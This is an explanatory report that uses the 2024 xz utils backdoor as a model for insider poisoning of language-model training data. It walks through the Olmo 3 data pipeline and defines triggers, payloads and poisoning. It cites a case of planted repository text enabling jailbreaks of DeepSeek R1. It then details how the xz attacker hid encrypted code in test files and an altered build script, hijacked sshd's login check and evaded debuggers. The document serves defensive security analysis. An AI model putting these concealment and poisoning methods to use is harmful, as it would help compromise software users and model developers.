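# The 2024 xz utils backdoor as a model for insider poisoning of AI training data

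## Software releases, training corpora and backdoors: the basic terms

The xz utils backdoor was malicious code that a trusted maintainer hid in a small compression library in early 2024. Linux systems across the world use that library, but almost nobody had looked closely at the files that held the code. Developers of language models also depend on files that almost nobody reads, on a far larger scale. The case raises the question of whether an insider at an AI developer could hide a backdoor in a model through its training data.

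The programmer Russ Cox reconstructed the xz case in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). Someone using the name Jia Tan did good work on the project for more than two years, became a maintainer, and then published two releases whose binary test files concealed an attack on the remote-login program of several Linux systems. Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, disclosed the backdoor on 29 March 2024, before most Linux systems had adopted the new versions.

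### From source code to an installed program

Open-source software starts as source code, text that programmers write and anyone may read. A project keeps this text in a repository, which records each change, called a commit, and the name attached to it. People without authority over the project send their changes to a maintainer, who reviews them by reading the code, then accepts or rejects them. Maintainers can usually add their own commits directly, so on a project with one or two maintainers, a maintainer's commits may go unreviewed.

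Source code written in a language such as C must be compiled into machine code before a computer can run it. A build script specifies which files to compile, with which options, and for which kind of machine. Many older Unix programs, including xz, use autoconf, a tool that reads a short settings file and generates a long script named "configure". As Cox explains in *The xz attack shell script* (2024), projects customarily include the generated script and its supporting files in the published release but not in the repository.

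The published release is an archive file called the release tarball. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, gives several reasons why people still build from tarballs instead of copying the repository. The practice is older than Git, the version-control system that most projects now use. A tarball also fixes the exact state of the code at release, takes less space, and can include ready-made manuals and configure scripts, so the recipient needs fewer tools and does less work. It is therefore normal for a tarball to differ from its repository, as Przymus and Durieux (2025) also say in *Wolves in the Repository*. This means that someone can read the whole repository without reading everything that other people will build. The xz attacker used that gap. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, found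 that the line that triggered the attack was in the tarballs but not in the repository.

Few users build software themselves. They run a Linux distribution such as Debian or Fedora, which is a collection of programs maintained by volunteers or staff. These maintainers fetch each project's release, build it, and publish it as a package that a computer can install with one command. New versions normally go to experimental branches before they reach the stable edition. Installing a package also installs the other packages it needs, called dependencies, so a user may run a library for years without having chosen it or heard its name.

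An attacker can interfere at any link of this chain. SLSA, a security specification maintained by an industry group, gives examples of real attacks on different links. A contractor with access to SushiSwap's repository committed a change that redirected cryptocurrency to the contractor. At SolarWinds, attackers compromised the build platform so that it added malicious behaviour to each build. At Codecov, an attacker used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the location where users downloaded the program. Of these three attacks, careful reading of source code could have caught only the contractor's. For the other two, the specification recommends provenance, a record of where a file came from and what process produced it. Provenance can prove that a package came from a certain source, but not that the people behind the source were honest, a limit that matters for both xz and training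 data.

### From a web page to a trained model

A language model's behaviour comes from its parameters, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The text it learns from is its corpus. Most developers of strong models keep their corpora private, so the clearest public account comes from Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI with 7 billion or 32 billion parameters. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe each step of the data pipeline in *Olmo 3*, and they published the data and code with the models.

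The team first collected 104 snapshots of the web, up to the end of 2024, from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies web pages in bulk. They then extracted the readable text from the page code. Finally, they filtered out pages from a blocklist of spam and adult sites, along with pages that were too short or too long, had too many symbols or too much internal repetition, contained common spam phrases, or were not in English.

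Software removed duplicates in three passes. The first deleted exact copies, which it found by comparing a short fingerprint of each document's text. The second deleted near-copies, such as the same article on two sites with different headers. The third deleted long passages that recurred across documents, keeping at least one instance of each. The number of web documents fell as follows:

| Stage | Web documents remaining |
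|---|---|
| After collection and extraction | 252.6 billion |
| After filtering | 38.8 billion |
| After deletion of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After deletion of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After deletion of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final pretraining mix | 3.15 billion |

The last drop in the table comes from mixing, in which developers decide how much of each kind of text to train the model on. A small classifier sorted the web documents into 24 topics. Another, trained to distinguish helpful answers and conversations from ordinary web text, scored their quality. Dividing each topic into 20 quality bands gave 480 bins. To set the proportions of topics and sources, the team trained many tiny models, of 30 million parameters each, on different mixtures, measured their performance on test tasks, and fitted a formula that predicted performance from the mixture. They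 then chose the mixture with the best predicted score, which gave science, mathematics and software a far larger share than they have on the web.

Within a topic, a quality score assigned by a program decided how often a document appeared. In one example that Ettinger and colleagues plot, the bottom 40% of documents drop out and the top 5% appear seven times. Apart from the blocklist of web addresses, the filters for web text do not depend on who wrote a page or why. How often planted text gets through them is an empirical question.

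The finished pretraining corpus, Dolma 3 Mix, holds 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from 3.87 billion documents. About 76% of the tokens come from Common Crawl, 13.6% from academic PDFs and 6.9% from program code. The rest is mathematical text and a little from encyclopaedias. The team chose this mix from a cleaned pool of 9.31 trillion tokens and 9.97 billion documents. A person who glanced at one document of the final mix every second, without stopping, would need more than 120 years to finish.

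Some of these sources were collections that other people had already curated. The code came from Stack-Edu and the mathematical web pages from FineMath, so the Olmo team inherited their builders' choices, much as a program inherits its dependencies.

Training on this corpus is called pretraining, and it teaches the model language and general knowledge. Pretraining and the rest of base-model training together use over 90% of the computing. The next stage, mid-training, uses a smaller selection of data meant to strengthen particular skills. For Olmo 3, it covered about 100 billion tokens in 236 million documents. More than half of that came from sources the team labels synthetic, such as generated mathematics problems, question-and-answer pairs and worked reasoning. Olmo 3 then went through a short extra stage of training on long documents.

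Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. The model first imitates example answers, then learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally practises tasks for which it receives a reward. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), which compares the data behind several open models, puts Olmo 3's post-training data at 45 billion tokens.

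Because of these size differences, the same passage planted by an insider would make up about 60 times as large a share of the mid-training mix as of the pretraining corpus, and about 130 times as large a share of the post-training data. Only experiments can show whether a larger share also means more influence over the model. Developers also assemble the data for the later stages by hand from chosen datasets, so an outsider's web page is less likely to end up there by chance.

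### Backdoors, poisoning and the people behind them

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, in software or in a model, that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. For example, a coding assistant has a backdoor if it normally writes sound programs but leaves a security hole whenever a particular company's name appears in the user's files. The company name is the trigger, the input that activates the backdoor, and the security hole is the payload, what the backdoor does once activated. In xz, the trigger was a login attempt with a key that only the attacker held, and the payload was the power to run any command on the victim's machine. Some security writers use "payload" for the malicious file itself, but that sense fits models badly because a backdoored model contains no separate malicious file.

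The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a standard vocabulary for attacks on machine learning, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It calls the trigger a "backdoor pattern" and gives the example of an image classifier that assigns the attacker's chosen label to any picture with a small square of white pixels added. It also notes that a trigger must be rare in normal use. If it were common, ordinary users would set off the backdoor and someone would notice.

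In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters part of the training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. A poisoned document is a training document planted for that purpose. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model's parameters or the training process directly. An engineer who plants a backdoor by editing a model's saved parameters is therefore carrying out model poisoning, even if the backdoor looks the same to users as one created by data poisoning.

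A case from 2025 illustrates the data route. According to Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 then learned from, which let users bypass the model's safety restrictions.

Poisoning can change a model's behaviour without creating a backdoor. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted text that favoured one of two rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus, and tested whether the trained models favoured the same company. Such a bias needs no trigger and appears in answers to ordinary questions, so an evaluator who thinks to ask about the two companies can find it. A backdoor is harder to find because the evaluator has to guess the trigger.

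An insider is someone with legitimate access to the code, data or systems they attack. SLSA describes the insider threat in software as "an authorized individual introducing an unauthorized change", and the SushiSwap contractor fits that description. In model training, the equivalent would be an engineer who secretly adds a file to the folder of documents waiting for mid-training.

An outsider can only publish material and hope that a developer collects it. Pliny was an outsider to DeepSeek. Graf and colleagues also study an outsider, an attacker who can post comments on public web pages but cannot see or change the developer's data, code or parameters, and does not control which pages a crawler will copy. Most of what outsiders publish may never reach a model.

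The boundary between outsider and insider is easier to cross than the definitions suggest. Jia Tan began as an outsider whose patches needed a maintainer's approval, and became an insider by being useful. Banerjee and Aarne open with an imagined attack in which foreign intelligence officers steal the credentials of pretraining engineers, study the company's data filters from inside, and then plant poisoned text in public code. The officers gain an insider's view without earning anyone's trust, so vetting employees would do little to stop them.

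### What the evidence can show

Four kinds of evidence bear on whether an insider could repeat the xz attack with training data, and they differ widely in what they can prove.

Investigators have examined the xz attack in unusual depth. Przymus and Durieux gathered 1,020 commits, 307 mailing-list messages and 2,944 events from GitHub, the site that hosted the project, and classified the attacker's activities by hand. From such a full record, researchers can establish what the attacker did, in what order, and which safeguards failed, but not how common such attacks are. Przymus and Durieux acknowledge that their study rests on a single case. The xz attack was also caught, whereas undetected attacks would leave no comparable record, so the flaws that exposed it may be untypical.

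Studying data pipelines can show which routes into a corpus exist and how much text could enter through them. Graf and colleagues, for example, scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl for comment sections where a stranger might plant text, and ran simulated comments through filters like those used for Olmo 3. Such studies can only describe pipelines that developers have published, and private ones may be stricter or looser.

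Controlled experiments can show cause and effect, because the researcher knows exactly what went into the corpus and can train matching models with and without the material being tested. Their weakness is that the models are small. The largest model that Graf and colleagues pretrained had 1.3 billion parameters, about one twenty-fifth the size of the biggest Olmo 3 model, which is itself small compared with the leading commercial systems. A result at that scale is firm evidence about small models but weaker evidence about large ones, unless the effect holds steady as the models grow.

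The remaining kind is reasoning from one domain to another, and the comparison with xz depends on it. The main difficulty, which Banerjee and Aarne point to, is that programmers write explicit instructions and a security tool can flag a changed line of code, whereas a model learns patterns from its data and a poisoned document leaves nothing in the finished model that a reader could pick out. An instruction hidden in a build script runs whenever its conditions are met, while one document among billions may have no effect at all. Conclusions about people and institutions, such as how trust builds up and which files go unread, can carry over from xz fairly directly. The xz record has no counterpart to the number of planted documents needed to change a model, which researchers can learn only by training models.

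## How a trusted maintainer hid the xz backdoor

Jia Tan spent most of the attack doing ordinary work on a small project, and added the malicious files only in early 2024. By then Jia Tan could publish releases, which were needed to distribute one essential part of the backdoor that never entered the repository.

### From first patch to first release

Lasse Collin designed the .xz file format, with some help, between 2005 and 2008 and maintained the software afterwards without pay. The format spread because its files are about 70% the size of those in the older gzip format, and Linux developers came to use it for the kernel. Yet Przymus and Durieux describe the project as stagnant in 2021, with one maintainer and about ten active people in its chat channel.

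In *Timeline of the xz open source attack*, Jia Tan first appears on 29 October 2021, with a patch (a proposed change) that added a settings file for text editors. Jia Tan sent a fix for a build problem a month later, then more patches that Cox considers harmless even in hindsight. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's code, and did so competently according to Przymus and Durieux. On 7 February 2022, Collin merged the first commit under Jia Tan's email address. It added a few safety checks on the program's inputs.

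Then strangers began to complain. On 22 April 2022 someone signing as Jigar Kumar objected that Collin had not merged one of Jia Tan's patches, although he had accepted four others. On 19 May someone using the name Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised for being slow and said that Jia Tan might take a bigger role, because Collin's resources were too limited. The messages grew harsher. "Progress will not happen until there is new maintainer," Kumar wrote on 7 June. Collin answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that xz was an unpaid hobby project. Ens offered sympathy and suggested that he hand over part of the project. Kumar publicly asked Jia Tan why they could not commit the patch themselves. On 29 June Collin wrote that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

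Cox concludes that this campaign worked, but the emails also allow a weaker reading, in which the pressure affected the timing of the handover more than the decision itself. Collin had raised the idea of a bigger role for Jia Tan on 19 May, when the campaign had barely begun, and he kept citing Jia Tan's help off the mailing list as the reason.

Przymus and Durieux found that eight new people wrote to the project's mailing list in this period, on top of 29 earlier participants. Six of the eight were active at no other time. Collin thanked contributors in 65 commit messages, compared with a median of 16 in earlier years. Some of that activity was presumably genuine, and the researchers found no direct link between the accounts that behaved oddly.

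The handover happened gradually. By September 2022 Jia Tan was posting release plans to the mailing list. On 30 November Collin replaced his personal address for bug reports with one that reached both of them. On 30 December Jia Tan merged a batch of changes directly into the repository, the earliest clear evidence of commit access. The project also moved to GitHub that winter. Przymus and Durieux say Jia Tan created the project's GitHub organisation, while Cox says Jia Tan joined it in October. Either way, Jia Tan gained a strong position on the site where most people would look for xz.

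The date of Jia Tan's first release depends on what counts as making one. Przymus and Durieux give 13 December 2022, while Cox's timeline gives 18 March 2023, for version 5.4.2. According to notes from Collin's later review of the commits, published online by Tukaani, his umbrella project for xz, Jia Tan signed the 5.4.2 tag, which marks the version in the repository, but Collin built and signed the tarballs. Jia Tan built the tarballs for 5.2.12 and for 5.4.3 to 5.4.6. Collin has since checked all five of those releases and found nothing malicious.

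One of those five, version 5.4.5, almost caused an argument. Before its official release, Collin, the co-maintainer, noticed that the tarballs recorded the wrong file owners and permissions, probably because Jia Tan had typed the standard packaging command instead of the project's own. Jia Tan would not admit to this simple mistake, even though doing so would have ended Collin's questions. Collin built a tarball himself, compared it with Jia Tan's, found no other difference and let the release go ahead.

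In March 2023 Jia Tan changed the settings of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs random input to find bugs, so that its reports on xz came to them. In January 2024 Jia Tan moved the xz website to GitHub. According to Collin's statement on the incident, Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024), Jia Tan had access only to what GitHub hosted, including one subdomain, and never to Tukaani's main website or the project's own copy of the repository. On 20 March 2024, after the backdoor had been published, Collin proposed listing Jia Tan beside himself as a maintainer of the xz code in the Linux kernel. Cox sees no sign that Collin knew anything was wrong.

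### What the ordinary work looked like

Przymus and Durieux say Jia Tan was involved for 2.6 years, though the dates they give, 29 October 2021 to 28 March 2024, come to about two years and five months. They labelled every changed line as code, documentation, tests or translation, and found that documentation and translation outweighed code. Jia Tan wrote mostly code in 2022, did mostly maintenance in 2023, and returned to code in the first months of 2024. They interpret the documentation and translation work as an easy way to build credit, because it fills the record with regular activity and few people examine it closely.

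Line counts probably exaggerate the pattern, since a single update to the Spanish translation changed over 400 lines. The rest included substantial work, such as a large rewrite of part of the decompression code, added under Jia Tan's name in February 2024. Collin had asked for this rewrite and still considers it good. His notes on the other commits are mostly the word "OK", with an occasional complaint. He reverted one change within days, and he accepted some additions he found useless because Jia Tan kept insisting on them. Without hindsight, the commits look like the work of a productive and slightly stubborn colleague.

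Przymus and Durieux also suspect that Jia Tan produced translations with automatic tools, because there were more languages than one person could know. Collin checked the translation files for the last versions and found them sound. He could see why some differed from the translators' own files, often because someone had adjusted spacing to keep text aligned.

Eight of Jia Tan's commits contained malicious material. The programmer Alejandro Colomar counted 690 commits by Jia Tan across all branches of the repository, which would make about one in 86 malicious. The true share is somewhat higher, because the count includes copies of the same change on several branches.

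### Code inside files that have no source

The backdoor targeted sshd, the server program that handles remote logins on most Linux machines. On its own, sshd does not use xz, but Debian, Fedora and some other distributions modify it to notify systemd, the program that starts and supervises services, when it is ready. The modified sshd loads a systemd library, which loads liblzma, the library part of xz, so any code in liblzma runs inside sshd. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS leave sshd unmodified, so the backdoor could not reach it this way.

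The attackers needed to get about 88 kilobytes of compiled machine code into liblzma. A file of machine code in a repository of readable source would have raised questions immediately, so they compressed and scrambled it and stored it among the test files.

Developers test a decompressor on a folder of sample archives, some valid and some deliberately broken, to check that it accepts the valid ones and rejects the broken ones. Many of the samples in the xz folder have no readable original because someone made them byte by byte in a hex editor. Long before Jia Tan arrived, the folder's README already stated that for many of the files there was no better "source code" than the files themselves. Reviewers would therefore not expect to be able to read a new sample.

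On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan added five samples in one commit, describing them in the commit message as a few test files. Two of them contained the attack. One had a name that marked it as corrupt, and Jia Tan's README entry described it as three compressed sections with the middle one damaged. This was true but incomplete, because the damage was only a swap of a few byte values, which anyone who knew the values could reverse. The other file was presented as a large valid archive, and it did decompress correctly. Gynvael Coldwind, whose analysis appeared in the discussion under Freund's disclosure, found that its contents alternated between 1,024 repetitions of the letter A and 2,048 bytes that looked like noise but were the hidden material.

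Freund noticed that version 5.6.0 contained no test that used these files, which is odd for files added as test inputs. But according to Collin's notes, the project's main test script picks up files in the folder by name pattern, so it tried to decompress any new sample even if nobody had written a test for it. The new files had no specific test in February, and in March Jia Tan added one for the "corrupt" file. Collin counts that commit among the malicious ones.

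### A build script outside the repository

The test files could do nothing by themselves because no part of the normal build ran them. According to Collin's statement, they remain harmless in the repository because the code that started the attack was never in it.

That code sat in build-to-host.m4, a helper file that autoconf uses to generate the configure script. Many projects include the original, which comes from Gnulib, a shared collection of such helpers. Like the configure script, these helpers normally appear only in the tarball, where a packaging command copies them. In February 2024 Jia Tan committed a change that made the version-control system ignore build-to-host.m4. Collin considers the change correct in itself, because the system should ignore all generated helpers.

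Jia Tan put an altered copy of a Gnulib helper file in the tarballs for 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. Collin Funk, a programmer who replied to Freund on the day of the disclosure, compared it with the original and found around two dozen added lines and a version number raised from 3 to 30. The new lines had comments in the style of the real ones and variable names with the usual prefixes. In *The xz attack shell script*, Cox says the result would look fairly plausible to anyone who thought to check. Helper files of this kind are hard to read even when they contain nothing malicious. One added command appeared to deal with line endings but only copied its input unchanged. Another found the malicious test file by searching the release for a pattern of hash signs and letters, so the file's name appeared nowhere in the script.

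Someone who read the whole repository would have found a few unreadable test files but no code that opened them, because that code was only in the release tarball.

### From test file to finished library

People who build xz from a tarball first run the configure script, which examines the machine, and then a program called make, which does the compiling. The hidden code ran in both phases:

1. During configuration, the altered helper found the "corrupt" test file, reversed the byte exchange, decompressed the result and ran it as a script.
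2. This short script opened the "large" test file, discarded the runs of A's and joined the pieces between them. In version 5.6.1 the joined data came to 33,707 bytes. The last 2,475 of these, once unscrambled and decompressed, formed a second and longer script.
3. The longer script checked the machine and the build, then inserted extra lines at scattered points in the Makefile, the file of instructions for make. One of these lines started the whole chain again.
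4. When make ran, the longer script took the first 31,232 bytes of the joined data, decrypted them with a variant of an old cipher called RC4, and decompressed them into the finished machine code.
5. It compiled an altered copy of one genuine xz source file, merged the machine code into the result, put that in place of the honest version and deleted its working files.

The chain used standard text tools, the shell, the compiler and xz itself, none of which would look out of place on a build machine. The lines added to the Makefile used names that resembled the automatically generated ones around them, though some made no sense on inspection, such as a variable labelled as a directory that held the name of a file. The script never wrote the altered source file to disk, and it had the compiler record the genuine file's name, so that anyone who later used a debugger would see that name instead.

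The longer script stopped silently unless the build met several conditions. It had to be for Linux on x86-64, the processor family of most servers and PCs, and it had to use the GNU compiler and linker to produce a shared library. It also had to be part of making a Debian package or an RPM package, the format that Fedora and Red Hat use. Some of these conditions were practical, since the machine code would not have worked elsewhere. Freund thought the last one was probably there to hinder investigators, because a suspicious programmer who downloaded the tarball and built it by hand would have got a clean library.

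### Taking over the login check

The attackers could not change the code of sshd, a separate program, so they made the finished library interfere with it through the way Linux connects programs to libraries.

When a program starts, a part of the system called the dynamic loader fills in a table with the memory address of each library function the program uses. On GNU systems, a mechanism called an indirect function, or ifunc, lets an address depend on the processor. The library supplies a small function, called a resolver, that examines the processor and returns the address of the fastest suitable version. xz used an ifunc to choose between a fast and a plain way of computing checksums, the short numbers used to detect damage to a file.

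Someone signing as Hans Jansen proposed ifunc support for xz in June 2023. Collin merged the first patches and reworked the code, and Jia Tan merged Collin's final version. The change made xz slightly faster. Cox thinks that, on its own, it could be an innocent optimisation, and Przymus and Durieux think its purpose is still unclear. But it gave the backdoor a way to run its own code inside every program that loaded liblzma, before that program had properly started.

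The genuine resolver called a function whose name began with two underscores to get information about the processor. The altered source file instead called a function from the hidden machine code, whose name began with only one underscore. This function returned the correct processor information and also ran the backdoor's code.

The hidden code's timing depended on a safety measure. On the affected systems, the loader fills in sshd's whole address table at startup and then locks it, so that an intruder who later manages to overwrite memory cannot redirect the program's functions. Resolvers run before the lock, so the hidden code was guaranteed a moment when the table was still writable.

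The code targeted the entry for RSA_public_decrypt, a cryptography library function that sshd uses to verify users who log in with an RSA key. The loader had not yet reached that entry when liblzma's resolver ran. Freund found that the code attached a listener to the loader, waited for the loader to reach the entry, wrote its own address there and removed the listener.

After that, every login with an RSA key passed through the backdoor. Such a key includes a very large number supplied by the connecting user, and the backdoor read the attacker's message from that number. It accepted only messages made with one particular private key. Whoever held that key could run commands on the machine before proving their identity, or log in with any password. For everyone else, the hidden function called the real cryptography code and the login went on as usual but more slowly, and the delay led Freund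 to investigate.

To avoid being watched, the code also did nothing if someone started sshd from an ordinary terminal session, with certain debugging settings on, or under some debuggers. When Freund started the server by hand, he could not reproduce the slow logins until he launched it with almost no environment variables, as systemd would.

### Updates and a plan for more of them

Version 5.6.0 came out on 24 February 2024, and in some configurations the hidden code soon crashed or triggered errors in Valgrind, a tool that detects misuse of memory. To fix this, Jia Tan had to replace two test files that were supposed to be fixed samples, and needed a reason for doing so. The reason given in the 9 March commit was that the original files came from random data on Jia Tan's own machine, while the new ones used a constant seed so that others could recreate them. This was plausible because careful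 developers prefer test data that they can recreate. Jia Tan had used a similar opening in January, when Collin mentioned in passing a compression setting in two earlier samples. Collin now believes that his remark gave Jia Tan "a good excuse" to change something in the backdoor.

Version 5.6.1, published the same day, reduced the need for such excuses. Its longer script searched the test folder for files containing either of two pairs of unusual marker strings, and would extract, decode and run whatever lay between them. Rein Fernhout, who extracted the scripts from both versions and posted them in the discussion under Freund's post, found no file that matched. Coldwind and Cox report the same, and both took the search to be preparation for scripts that the attackers had not yet added. The attackers could then have changed how the backdoor entered the library by adding one more sample to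 a folder that had been collecting samples for years.

The search also came before most of the conditions described above. Jonathan Schleifer raised this in the same discussion, and Cox's walkthrough of the script lists the steps in that order. So a script added later could have run on Linux machines that built xz by hand, not only on those that made Debian or RPM packages.

Meanwhile Jia Tan and others pressed the distributions to adopt the new versions. Jia Tan wrote to a Fedora developer on 27 February and on 28 March asked Ubuntu to update xz. Hans Jansen, absent since the ifunc patches, returned on 25 March to ask Debian for 5.6.1. The attackers may have been short of time. On 29 February a developer proposed that systemd's library should stop loading liblzma automatically, which would have closed the route into sshd, and the systemd project accepted the change on 5 March. The security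 researcher Kevin Beaumont has speculated that news of this plan hurried the attack. The idea had been public since late January, so the attackers could have known about it, but nobody has shown that they did. Przymus and Durieux suggest the timing may instead reflect the releases that Red Hat and Debian both had due in the following months.

### When the attack began

Przymus and Durieux date the first malicious commit to 22 January 2024, whereas Cox starts the attack on 23 February. Collin's notes mostly settle the difference in favor of January. He marks eight commits as part of the backdoor, the same number that Przymus and Durieux report, and the earliest is from January.

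| Date in 2024 | What the commit was supposed to do |
|---|---|
| 22 January | Add two test files for RISC-V, a type of processor |
| 23 January | Use a smaller compression setting in those two files |
| 23 February | Add a few test files |
| 8 March | Fix an error that Valgrind reported |
| March | Fix typing errors in the checksum code |
| 9 March | Update the RISC-V test files |
| March | Test that xz can read part of the "corrupt" file |
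| 9 March | Update two test files |

The project's history confirms the January dates. *xz 5.6.1 "good" tests*, by the GitHub user oogali (2024), prints the record for one of the RISC-V files, which shows Jia Tan adding it late on 22 January and changing it on 23 January and 9 March. Collin describes the first of the eight as preparation for the backdoor. The hidden scripts extract nothing from the RISC-V files, so the files' exact purpose is uncertain. Cox's date of 23 February is also correct, because it is when the two files that carry the attack were added.

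The attackers had started work before either date. The longer script looked for a source file under a name that Collin gave it only on 11 January, when he reorganised the checksum code. Cox infers that an earlier draft of the script looked for the old name and that Collin's change accidentally broke it. Collin's notes say that Jia Tan disliked the reorganisation at first but accepted it in January. This is consistent with Cox's inference but doesn't prove it, because developers often resist having their code moved.

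Jia Tan also sabotaged xz's use of Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a program give up its own access to files, so that an attacker who takes it over can do less damage. The xz command uses Landlock if the build finds it available, which the build checks by trying to compile a tiny test program. Jia Tan submitted a change described as an improvement to this test. In the CMake version, one of two for the build systems that xz supports, the change put a full stop on a line of its own. The test program could then never compile, so CMake builds always treated Landlock as missing.

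Cox dates the stray full stop to 28 February and places it in the configure script, while Przymus and Durieux give 26 February and the CMake file. The Git history supports the second account. In the discussion that Freund started, Loganaden Velvindron traced the full stop to a commit that Jia Tan wrote on 26 February, and Collin (2024) repaired the CMake file by removing only that character. The dates probably differ because Git records when someone writes a change separately from when someone adds it to the project. Cox notes that Git lists Collin as the person who added this change, and thinks Collin overlooked the full stop.

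The purpose of the sabotage is unclear. It had no effect on sshd, because Landlock protects the xz command and not the library. Collin also did not need to repair the test used by the configure script, through which the backdoor entered packages. Cox suspects the sabotage was preparation for some other attack. A typo would look the same in the file, but Collin calls it sabotage, and the change's author and timing make an accident hard to believe.

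Jia Tan's first hostile act may have been an earlier change to libarchive, a separate library for archive files, though the evidence for this is weaker. Tavis Ormandy, also replying to Freund, pointed out the odd change, which replaced a function that strips control characters from error messages with one that lets them through. Ormandy thought it minor in itself but a little suspicious given what Jia Tan did later, and the libarchive project has reversed it.

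### Who was behind the name

Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan, and it is not known whether the name covered one person or a team. Freund thought it unlikely that an intruder had taken over an honest developer's computer, because Jia Tan had discussed the supposed fixes on various mailing lists over several weeks. Collin's statement and notes treat Jia Tan as the author of the attack.

The accounts behind the 2022 complaints left slightly more evidence. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who observed that many of their email addresses appear nowhere else on the internet, even in collections of stolen data. The Intercept's *The Other Players Who Helped (Almost) Make the World’s Biggest Backdoor Hack* adds that some of the accounts used Proton Mail, an encrypted email service, and that their encryption keys dated from the day of their first message or a few days before. Users can replace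 such keys, so the accounts may be older. Molly, a system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation who uses one name, told The Intercept that the pattern resembled the networks of fake accounts common on social media, but that it might be a coincidence. She saw no indication whether a state, a criminal group or a lone developer was responsible.

The most specific theory about Jia Tan's employer failed within days. Each commit records the time zone of the computer that made it. On 10 April 2024, *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for* (Colomar, 2024) reported that 676 of Jia Tan's 690 commits carried the zone eight hours ahead of universal time, which covers China, the Philippines and part of Siberia, among other places. The other 14 carried zones two or three hours ahead. Colomar based a theory about visits to one country's intelligence service on those 14, and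 he took an unusually large commit of 12 February as a sign that the attack had entered a new phase.

That commit was the decompression rewrite Collin had requested. Collin had made the final edits himself and, by agreement, committed it under Jia Tan's name. In his notes, he lists this as one of several mundane ways a commit can end up with a colleague's time zone. On 12 April Colomar withdrew his reading of four other entries. Those entries probably arose when Jia Tan reapplied some of Collin's commits and kept Collin's dates. Colomar called the matter a red herring and concluded that everything Jia Tan had done carried the eight-hour zone. Bachmeyer (2024) replied in the same thread that the red herring had already received a good deal of press.

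The UTC+8 time zone on Jia Tan's commits is weak evidence of where Jia Tan lived, because a computer records whatever zone its owner sets. Someone who kept up an invented identity for more than two years could also have changed that setting. Little is known about Hans Jansen either. Jansen proposed the feature that the backdoor needed and later promoted the release that contained it, but Cox found no other trace of that person online.

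## How the xz backdoor was found and which checks had missed it

### A benchmark on a busy machine

Andres Freund was trying to measure a tiny difference in speed in PostgreSQL, the database program he works on, and needed his computer to do as little else as possible. He noticed that some sshd processes were using a surprising amount of processor time. He explained this on the day of the disclosure in a comment on the Linux news site LWN (andresfreund, 2024, *A backdoor in xz*), and said that, contrary to the usual story, he had not noticed any delay when logging in.

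Those processes came from automated scanners that try to log in to any machine they can reach on the internet, as Freund explained on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast (2024). Their attempts used wrong usernames and failed at once, so they should have needed almost no processor time. Freund ran a profiler, which records where a program spends its time, and found that much of it was spent in liblzma code that the profiler could not match to a named function. He then remembered that Valgrind, a memory-checking tool, had reported errors during his automated PostgreSQL tests a few weeks earlier, after some package updates. He wrote that finding the backdoor "really required a lot of coincidences." One was his experience, which he described on the podcast Oxide and Friends as about 15 years of work on PostgreSQL, much of it benchmarking and profiling.

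For his report, Freund timed a login attempt by a user who did not exist. It took 0.299 seconds before the backdoored library was installed and 0.807 seconds afterwards. The extra half second came from the hidden code, which searched tables of function names in memory to find the login check it replaced. The search ran whenever sshd started, so on his older computer even printing sshd's help text took about half a second instead of 0.01 seconds.

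Freund first thought someone had tampered with Debian's package and wrote to Debian's security team. After tracing the code to the project's own tarballs, he reported it to a private mailing list for distribution security staff. He did not tell the xz project, because one of its maintainers seemed to be involved. Debian went back to an older version on 28 March 2024, and Freund published his report the next day, 34 days after version 5.6.0 was released. By then the backdoor had reached Debian's unstable and testing branches, Fedora's development branch and the beta of Fedora 40. Within hours Delalande (2024) replied to Freund, hoping that recent Linux kernel patches involving Jia Tan would get extra scrutiny.

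### Warnings with innocent explanations

People had noticed problems with the new versions from the first day. The dates and explanations below come from *Timeline of the xz open source attack*.

| Date in 2024 | Event | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Gentoo sees crashes in 5.6.0 | Apparently a genuine bug in the new ifunc code |
| 4 March | Red Hat's distributions see Valgrind errors in liblzma | The backdoor |
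| 5 March | Jia Tan commits two fixes to the ifunc code | Genuine repairs, one linked to the Gentoo report |
| 8 March | Jia Tan commits a supposed fix for the Valgrind errors | A decoy |
| 9 March | Jia Tan replaces the two test files | The real fix for the Valgrind errors |

The Gentoo crashes were a false lead, because Gentoo's sshd does not load liblzma. They may still have helped the attackers. Users already knew that the ifunc code was new and faulty, so they had an innocent explanation for further errors from the same library. The commit of 8 March then gave anyone following the Valgrind reports a visible fix, but the change that mattered was in two files that were not human-readable. Even Freund did not pursue the Valgrind errors until a second symptom pointed to the same library.

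### Why the existing checks missed it

Code review was optional for xz maintainers. The commit that added the test files went straight into the main version without a pull request, the usual way to ask others to review a change on GitHub. In the audit *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, Debian developer Kekäläinen (2025) notes that the commit had no explanation and no accompanying test code, but finds that such sloppiness is too common to stand out. Review by other people did not always help either. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the critical path to implant backdoors* that libarchive's maintainers approved Jia Tan's suspicious change to error messages in 2021.

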